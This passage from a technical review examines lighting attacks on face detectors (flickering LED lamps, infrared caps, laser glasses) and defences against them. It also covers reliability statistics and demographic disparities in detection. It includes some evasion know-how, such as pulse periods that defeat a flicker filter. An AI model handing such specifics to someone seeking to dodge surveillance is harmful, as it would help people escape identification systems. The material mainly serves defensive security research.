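| 1,000 µs | 100% | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,200 µs | 100% | 100% | 26.7% |
| 1,400 µs | 100% | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| 1,600 µs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| 1,800 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all consistent with 30 pictures per pulse period, which would be ten of each volunteer. Despite the small number of people, the results for dlib and MTCNN up to 1,600 µs are important. A filter cannot add information about a face, so the bands must have confused the detectors while leaving enough of the face visible for detection.

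The sudden failure at 1,800 µs is harder to explain, because the bands are only an eighth wider than at 1,600 µs. Fang and colleagues report that the filter affected only the edges of the widest bands. A lower cut-off might have removed more of the bands, but it would also have blurred the eyes and mouth, whose light and dark areas are about as wide.

RetinaFace recovered less often than the two older detectors, possibly because dlib's detector adjusts for local contrast and can use faint edges, while RetinaFace may be more affected by the blur or the remaining stripes. That would not explain why RetinaFace's result fell from 66.7% to 26.7% and then rose again.

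The filter was less useful for recognition. At pulse periods of 600 and 800 µs, it stopped the systems from confusing two people in 13% to 52% of cases, depending on the recognition model and the period.

An attacker who expects this filter can use a pulse period of 1,800 µs. The lamp still flashes 556 times a second, well above the limit of 200. The filter may also make face detection worse in ordinary use, because it removes fine detail from clean pictures, but Fang and colleagues don't report how many faces the detectors found in filtered pictures without bands.

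They also tried inpainting, in which a neural network fills in missing parts of a picture with plausible content. They report that it helped little, but they show only example pictures and give no success rate. Even when inpainting works, it is risky for recognition because the network invents the features it fills in. A detector may find a face with an invented nose and mouth, but the embedding of that face could match the wrong person.

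*RIFLE* uses a newer kind of image-generating network and outperformed other restoration methods on photographs of flickering screens. The paper does not claim that the method works on light from LED lamps, and it excludes severe cases in which the bands have destroyed the picture content. The black bands in the flicker attack may both come from LED lamps and be that severe.

Bands are easier to detect than to repair. *RIFLE* found that screen flicker changes the brightness of a picture but hardly affects its colours. A fixed camera could compare the brightness of each row with a stored picture of the same background, and look for a regular pattern across the full width. This would distinguish lamp flicker from a striped shirt or a window blind, but would not show whether the flicker came from an attack or a cheap dimmable lamp. Lengthening the exposure helps in both cases, so it is the sensible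 first response.

### Training models on difficult light

The filter showed that many striped faces remain detectable in principle, so further training on such faces would probably help. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this, although Zhou's group suggests adversarial training, which adds attacked images to a model's training data.

Synthetic images could supply most of the examples. The program used for *RIFLE* imitates flicker by darkening bands of random width, spacing and angle, softening their edges and adding sensor noise. *VDFP* adds curved bands, which can occur when a camera lens distorts the picture. A program could imitate infrared by adding soft purple spots like those in *Invisible Mask*, and side light by changing the shading on a 3D model of a face. The program should add the light before it imitates clipping, because the strongest attacks work partly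 by destroying detail.

Training has worked well with natural light, as *AegisBench* and the tests on DARK FACE showed. But an attacker, unlike natural light, can adapt to the detector by looking for lighting that the training left out.

The measured gains against attackers are smaller. In digital tests, Zimmer and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of their infrared patterns from 95.16% to 62.89%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean signs. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours reduced the success rate by about as much, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Similar training barely affected dodging with Cohen and Sharif's printed glasses.

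In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that lighting attacks have become less effective as recognition systems have become more tolerant of changes in light. Systems may now tolerate ordinary changes such as shadows, but that doesn't guarantee they will tolerate stripes. RetinaFace, one of the stronger detectors, missed every striped face in the flicker study.

The survey also describes certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Most apply to a patch of limited size, such as a sticker. One of them, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the result changes. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the cover has to be larger than the patch, which is impossible when the light pattern fills the whole sign. Bands across a whole face raise the same problem. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have made little use of certified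 defences in face recognition.

### Low-light enhancement and quality checks

Brightening programs can help with naturally dark pictures, but they are a poor defence against most lighting attacks. A program can restore a row of pixels at 40% of its normal brightness by multiplying its values by 2.5, but a black row stays black apart from amplified noise. Infrared spots and lens glare already make the picture too bright, so brightening it further can only cause more clipping.

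Image-quality checks measure properties such as sharpness, the share of clipped pixels and the difference in brightness between the two sides of the face. If the values are poor, they prompt the user for a new picture rather than trying to repair the original. This is useful against crude glare, and the prompt tells an innocent user to move out of the sun. The checks have to cover the whole image as well as the face crop, because there is no crop when detection fails.

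An impersonator can plan for a quality check, as Cao and colleagues did by including the quality score in their search for coloured light. Stricter quality limits would stop more of these attacks but also reject more honest users.

### Looking for a body without a face

A missed face normally leaves no trace, so a second program can look for people or heads and report anyone who appears to face the camera for several seconds without a face being detected. This check should work well against the infrared cap, which lights only the face and leaves the shoulders and body unchanged.

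The check is less reliable when the light affects the whole picture. The laser stripes that Köhler and colleagues tested hid both people and vehicles from object detectors, and room flicker could also hide both the face and the body. Comparing the background with a stored picture would still reveal that something was wrong.

False alarms are the larger problem. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera each day and the detector misses 5% of them for innocent reasons. That is about the share that dlib's HOG detector missed in Bakker and colleagues' easier test on photographs. The system then flags 500 innocent people a day. If one attacker also passes each day and the check catches attackers 90% of the time, only about one flag in 560 is for an attacker.

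A second condition reduces false alarms. Suppose the system raises an alarm only if the picture also contains bands or suspicious spots, which it finds in 1% of the innocent cases and 80% of the attacks. The number of innocent people flagged falls to five a day, and about one in eight people flagged is an attacker, but the system now catches 72% of attackers instead of 90%.

Checking whether detections are consistent over time offers less protection. Zimmer and colleagues expect it to help little because their patterns fooled the software in nearly every frame, and the infrared cap prevented detection throughout a five-second video. The software could flag a face that disappears while the person is still there, but an attacker can switch the lamps on before entering the camera's view.

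### A second sensor

Adding a second camera that records a different kind of light forces the attacker to disturb both. An active infrared camera works well alongside a colour camera because visible projections and flickering LED lamps hardly affect it. It is vulnerable to other attacks, such as the infrared-absorbing ink that Xie and colleagues used against recognition models. Attackers can also target both sensors at once, as the VIPatch mask and sticker did with a visible and a thermal camera.

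The benefit of adding an infrared camera depends on how the system combines the two cameras' results. Suppose an attack hides the face from the colour camera in 95% of pictures, while the infrared camera misses 5% of faces for unrelated reasons. If detection by either camera is enough, the system misses the face in 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5% of pictures. If both cameras must detect it, the system misses it in about 95%.

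A surveillance search should therefore accept a face from either camera. A login system may need a face from both to stop impersonation, as Windows Hello now does, but an attacker can then lock the user out by blinding just one camera. The second camera also adds cost and collects more data about everyone who passes.

### Human review and safe responses

Light that people near the attacker cannot see often shows up clearly in the recorded picture as purple spots, glare or black stripes. A guard watching the camera feed would notice these, so the attacks rely on nobody watching. Wang and colleagues, who built the Agile laser glasses, assume that face recognition systems usually run without human observers, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the police search video automatically instead of watching it.

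However, reviewing the 500 daily flags in the example would take nearly three hours at 20 seconds each, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms for every real attack may stop looking carefully. Review is more practical at a staffed border gate, or after software has narrowed down the cases.

How a system responds to a missing face matters as much as noticing that the face is missing. A locked door should stay locked when the system detects no face, as with the gates that Wang and colleagues describe, so that an intruder gains nothing by evading detection. A gate that opened whenever it found no banned face would let in anyone who could hide from the detector. Similarly, a video search system should record that a person passed without a usable face, so that an investigator knows the search is incomplete.

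If the door stays locked when detection fails, an attacker can shut out legitimate users, which Fang and colleagues list as one purpose of their flicker attack. Users therefore need another way in, such as a card, a PIN or a member of staff. If the alternative is weaker than face recognition, an attacker may cause detection failures on purpose to reach it, so a four-digit PIN is a poor backup for a secure door. Emergency exits must open regardless of what the camera detects.

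A missing face alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because most people whose faces the system misses will not be attackers. They may be wearing a scarf, a medical mask or sunglasses, looking at a phone, or standing in low sun. Some have a facial difference or cannot hold their head upright. Others may want privacy, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the techniques attackers use can also protect people from unauthorised surveillance.

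Detectors also fail more often for some groups than for others. If a detector misses 3% of one group and 9% of another, members of the second group will be checked three times as often, even if everyone behaves the same way. Operators can measure this by comparing how often each group needs the alternative route. They can limit the harm by treating a failed detection as a technical fault, offering the alternative without questions, and deleting the record if nothing else looks suspicious.

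## How reliable landmark-based face detection is under hostile and ordinary lighting

Researchers have used light to make four well-known face detectors miss faces: a Haar cascade, dlib's HOG detector, MTCNN and RetinaFace. The owner of a door camera can't estimate from these tests how often to expect a failure, because each group tested a few people with its own choice of camera and lighting.

### How the studies compare

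The table compares four lighting attacks with one that uses no light. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) stuck printed patterns on people's cheeks to hide their faces from the detectors in phones and other devices. The range of people and equipment they tested is a useful benchmark for how widely the lighting attacks were tested.

| Study | People | Cameras | Detectors | Distance | Lighting | What the attacker knew |
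|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Visor (Yamada and colleagues) | 10 | One compact camera | Haar cascade | 1 to 20 m | Dim room, 67.5 lux | Which parts of the face the cascade compares |
| Infrared cap (Zhou and colleagues) | 1 | One | dlib, through AlignDlib | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing specific about the detector |
| Laser glasses (Wang and colleagues) | 15 | Colour CMOS camera | MTCNN in the test with all 15 people | 20 to 60 cm | Controlled laboratory | From everything about the system to nothing |
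| Flickering lamp (Fang and colleagues) | 3 | One phone, exposure fixed at 1/4000 s | dlib, MTCNN, RetinaFace | 18 to 28 cm | Researchers' own lamp | Only the detector's output |
| Printed patches (Ma and colleagues) | 17 | Four phones, a laptop, a surveillance camera | Closed commercial software | Varied | Varied | Nothing about the target; patterns calculated from public detectors |

The four lighting studies together involved at most 29 people. The 2,094 striped pictures in the flicker study show only three people, all in their early twenties, with 698 pictures of each. Nobody in the Privacy Visor tests was over 40.

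The detectors tested are also old, since even RetinaFace dates from 2019. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues observe that security research tends to lag behind new models and concentrate on classic ones. None of the four lighting studies tested SCRFD, YuNet or BlazeFace, which current open-source software uses. Croft and colleagues tested YOLOv8 and Google's MediaPipe in 2025, but with digital noise rather than light. It is therefore unclear how well current detectors withstand hostile light. A newer design does not guarantee resistance, because RetinaFace was the newest detector in the flicker study and missed every face.

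Researchers also chose conditions that suited their attacks, such as a dim room for infrared lamps and a very short exposure for flicker. That is reasonable in a first demonstration, but the survey cites only four papers that tested complete systems, such as phone unlocking, in uncontrolled conditions, compared with 26 that tested physical attacks in a controlled laboratory.

A determined attacker might sometimes exceed the published failure rates. Zhou and colleagues flooded the face with infrared without calculating a pattern to defeat the detector, and Fang and colleagues expect that an attacker who could see inside the model would find better flicker settings. In other cases, an ordinary camera on automatic settings might resist the same attack.

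### Whether landmarks are the weak point

Zhou and colleagues claim that their cap fools the "alignment model", which implies that landmarks are the weakness. The phrase "landmark-based face detection" implies the same. If landmarks were the weakness, a detector that doesn't need them should be much safer.

All four detectors decide whether a face is present without checking where its landmarks are. The Haar cascade and dlib's HOG detector decide before the landmark program starts, so a misplaced landmark cannot make them miss a face. MTCNN and RetinaFace compute the face score and the landmarks from shared internal features, but the software accepts or rejects the face by its score, so the face would still count as found if its landmarks were 50 pixels off.

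All four detectors rely on contrast around the eyes, nose and mouth, and so do landmark programs. Light that removes this contrast can cause both to fail, so the two failures are easy to confuse.

Comparisons of detectors under the same light give no consistent evidence that predicting landmarks makes a detector fragile. MTCNN and RetinaFace, which both predict landmarks, did slightly worse than dlib under the flickering lamp, but they found faces in the Privacy Visor pictures that the Haar cascade missed. On dark streets, DSFD, which predicts no landmarks, did better than RetinaFace, although both did badly.

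Results without an attack are just as mixed. *FairDeFace* (2025) ran five detectors on several collections of photographs. On the BFW collection, RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces, and SSD, which doesn't output landmarks, found almost none. MTCNN, which does, found nearly all. These differences may have nothing to do with lighting, but they suggest that a detector shouldn't be judged by whether it outputs landmarks or by its score on a single collection.

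These detectors also differ in their networks, training pictures and score thresholds. A fair comparison would train the same network with and without landmark output and test both versions on the same attacked faces. Deng and colleagues trained such a pair for RetinaFace, and the version with landmarks was slightly better on ordinary photographs, but they did not test it under hostile light. Attacks on other objects also count against the claim. Köhler and colleagues used laser stripes to hide vehicles, which have no facial landmarks, from general object detectors.

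Landmarks are a weakness at the next step, alignment. A system could skip alignment and crop the face to its bounding box, but then every tilted head would reach the recognition model uncorrected.

### Whether light destroys the evidence for a face

No detector can find a face if the picture no longer contains enough information to tell that one is there. When a detector misses a face despite having enough information, the software is at fault, and a better detector might succeed.

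Information theory gives one way to tell the two apart. Let X be the scene, Y the picture and g(Y) the picture after filtering. Then

I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The faces that dlib found again after Fang and colleagues' filtering must therefore have left enough evidence in the striped pictures. The reverse does not hold. A detector that still fails after filtering may have received too little information, or the filter may have been unsuitable.

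This matters for the widest stripes, where filtering recovered no faces at all. With an ideal lamp that is on for half of each pulse period T, and an exposure time t_e shorter than the off time, the share of completely black rows is

0.5 − t_e / T.

At the study's exposure of 250 µs, this gives 34% for a pulse period of 1,600 µs and 36% for 1,800 µs. Yet dlib found every filtered face at the first setting and none at the second. Nearly two thirds of the rows still received some light, so the evidence for a face is unlikely to have vanished between the two settings. The filter probably stopped working because the bands became too wide for it.

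Clipping across the whole face is different, because better software cannot help. A shorter exposure or a second camera might still record the face.

A simple check would be to ask people to mark the face in every picture where the detector missed it. If they can, the picture contains enough information to find the face. If they cannot, the camera is the more likely cause of the miss, although the picture might still contain some trace that only software could use. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues report such a check.

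### Why recognition accuracy hides missed faces

Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera. The detector finds 80% of their faces, and the recognition model matches 99% of those correctly. The whole system then correctly matches 792 people, or 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2%. An advertised accuracy of 99% would be true of the recognition model but would leave out the 200 people whose faces the detector missed.

Improving the model to 99.9% would add only seven people. Improving the detector so that it finds 90% of the faces would add 99.

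A worse detector can make face recognition look more accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 faces are well lit and 20 are badly lit, and the recognition model correctly matches 99% of the well-lit faces and 70% of the badly lit ones. If the detector finds all 100, the measured accuracy is 93.2%. If it misses the 20 badly lit faces, the measured accuracy rises to 99%, but the system correctly matches only 79.2% of the 100 people.

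Common test collections have this problem built in. LFW includes only faces that a Viola-Jones detector found, so it excludes any face too dark for that detector. The three recognition models in the flicker study score between 99.38% and 99.65% on LFW. Croft and colleagues add that much research on attacks starts with images already cropped, aligned and resized, which bypasses the early steps of a real system.

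### Failure-to-acquire rates

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of attempts in which a system does not obtain a usable face image. It includes missed faces and images that the system rejects for poor quality. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two usable images of the same person that wrongly fail. For a single attempt, the share of legitimate users whom the system turns away is

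FTA + (1 − FTA) · FNMR.

In the example, this is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 20.8%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition algorithms, mostly on stored photographs. Tests on stored photographs can measure how often an algorithm fails to extract a face, but not how often a camera at a gate fails to take a usable picture. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) comes closer to measuring that by testing cameras and software together on volunteers.

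DHS published results from tests in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), face capture and recognition each worked more than 99% of the time with CAT-2, the equipment that checks identity documents at airport security.

A prototype for registered travellers in the TSA PreCheck programme did worse. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* reports that it detected faces 88% to 97% of the time, although matching worked well. Even if matching succeeded 99% of the time, the whole system would have handled only 87% to 96% of attempts correctly. Andrew Rice explains on the news site MeriTalk that the software had to detect a face before it took the picture. The operators added a way to take the picture manually, which takes two to three seconds according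 to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

Earlier DHS tests also found that most errors occurred at the camera. In 2021, 601 people tried 50 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms. Three in four errors occurred while taking the photograph and the rest during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. Masks were a focus of that test, so many of the volunteers' faces were partly covered. In the 2022 test, 97% of errors occurred at the camera, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. Arun Vemury, who directed the DHS biometrics centre, said that such problems often have more to do with conditions like lighting than with image resolution.

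These rates include failures caused by lighting and by other factors, such as movement and head position, so they cannot be used to predict how many more faces a camera would miss in a darker hall. They also come from ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Differences by skin tone, age and gender

Face detectors are more likely to miss faces from some groups than from others. Dooley, Wei and colleagues ran the largest relevant test, in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They altered each of 66,662 photographs from four collections in 75 ways, for example by adding noise, blur, fog or brightness. They then ran three commercial detectors, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and three academic ones on the originals and the altered copies.

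Detection was always least stable for the oldest group. In 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, it was less stable for people whom labellers perceived as masculine, and in four it was less stable for those perceived as feminine. In the only collection with labels for skin type and lighting, all six detectors were less stable for people with darker skin.

In dim light, however, the difference between skin types fell to zero. This does not prove that the detectors treat both groups equally in dim light, because Dooley and colleagues had no correct boxes for the faces. They compared each altered picture with the detector's own output on the original, so a face missed in the original could not count as a loss.

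The study measures how much a disturbance changes a detector's output, not how many faces the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned faces and 70% of darker-skinned faces in dim originals, and added noise makes it miss a tenth of the faces it had found in each group. Its measured stability is 90% for both groups, but it now finds 81% of the lighter-skinned faces and 63% of the darker-skinned ones.

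Poor light should make facial features harder to detect on darker skin, because it reflects less light. If one person's skin reflects 40% of the light and another's 10%, the same exposure might give their cheeks pixel values of 120 and 30. With eye sockets half as bright as the cheeks, the contrast is 60 levels on the first face and 15 on the second, where noise can hide it more easily. In very strong light, pixels on the lighter face reach their maximum value first. Consistent with this, MeriTalk reports that some systems in a DHS test exposed darker skin poorly and, to a lesser extent, extremely light skin too. Melanin absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, so the difference between skin tones should be smaller with an active infrared camera.

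In more recent results, Rice also reports that the PreCheck prototype succeeded less often with darker-skinned volunteers. If 88% and 97% are the success rates for the worst and best groups, the prototype failed four times as often for the worst group as for the best.

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs from WIDER FACE by perceived ethnicity and sex, and trained the detector YOLOv5 on them. They removed the most blurred and most heavily covered faces and made the test pictures similarly difficult for each group, but the detector still found fewer Black faces. For example, a version trained without Asian faces found 85.7% of Black faces, 89.5% of White faces, 91.5% of Indian faces and 92.0% of Asian faces. The rate for Black faces fell to 83.5% when they were the group left out of training, so including them helped but did not close the gap. In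 a separate comparison by sex, the detector found 73.0% of male and 76.0% of female faces.

One person assigned the labels, and the results do not separate good light from bad. Moussi and colleagues recorded ethnicity instead of skin tone because lighting changes apparent skin tone in photographs. In their collection, Barack Obama's skin tone differs visibly between pictures. Studies that judge skin tone from photographs may therefore attribute some of the effect of poor lighting to skin tone.

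DHS reports no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone for CAT-2. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a DHS test of selfies with 48 combinations of software and phone. With controlled selfies, 44 combinations kept errors within 1% for every group. With uncontrolled selfies, 41 did, and some combinations made more errors for men, people over 60 and those with the darkest skin. Results were less even in the 2022 DHS test of cameras and algorithms, where only nine of 40 combinations identified at least 95% of people in all skin-tone groups, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023).

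The difference therefore seems to depend heavily on the equipment and conditions. It can be very small with a good camera in controlled light but can reappear when images are poorly exposed.

Quality checks can also create a difference between skin tones after the detector has found the face. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested the reference software for a draft international standard. Scores for average brightness and even lighting were lower for darker skin, but the overall quality score did not differ noticeably. A system that rejects pictures with a low brightness score would therefore reject darker-skinned people more often, even if its detector worked equally well for everyone.

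None of the four lighting studies compares attack success across skin tones. The two that report participants' ages included no older people, the group for whom detection was least stable in Dooley and colleagues' test.

### Consequences by use

When a phone fails to find its user's face, the user notices at once and can turn towards the light, try again or enter a PIN. If each attempt succeeds 88% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 98.6% of the time. But a second attempt in the same bad light may fail for the same reason, so retrying without moving helps less than this.

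A video search may leave no record of a face the detector misses, so an empty list of matches can mean either that the suspect was never there or that the detector missed their face.

How much an empty list should change the investigator's mind depends on the whole system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the suspect passed the camera. If the system correctly handles 79.2% of the people who pass, and false matches are negligible, the chance that the suspect was there despite the empty list is

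(0.5 × 0.208) / (0.5 × 0.208 + 0.5) = 17%.

An investigator who relied on the advertised 99% would calculate 1%. This mistake could lead the police to drop a correct lead or accept a false alibi.

People who wear infrared glasses for privacy cannot see what the camera recorded, so they do not know whether the glasses worked.

### What a reliability test should report

To show with 95% confidence that an attack works on at least 95% of people, researchers need to test it on 59 people and have it work on all of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A manufacturer needs the same result to show that a detector works for at least 95% of people in a given light, and needs 59 people from each group to make that claim for several groups.

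The report should then give:

- the results for each person, with age, gender and skin tone, the last of these measured with an instrument instead of judged from a photograph;
- the camera model, its infrared-cut filter, and results on automatic exposure as well as at any fixed setting;
- the light level at the face in lux, the direction of the light, and results for the same people with the attack device in place but switched off;
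- the detector's version and score threshold, with the number of false detections at that threshold;
- separate counts of missed faces, badly placed boxes, large landmark errors and failed matches, with the total number of attempts alongside each;
- the share of clipped or black pixels on the face, and whether people could find the faces that the detector missed.

For video, the report should also state the share of people the system did not detect in any frame, because a per-frame success rate does not show how many people it missed entirely.
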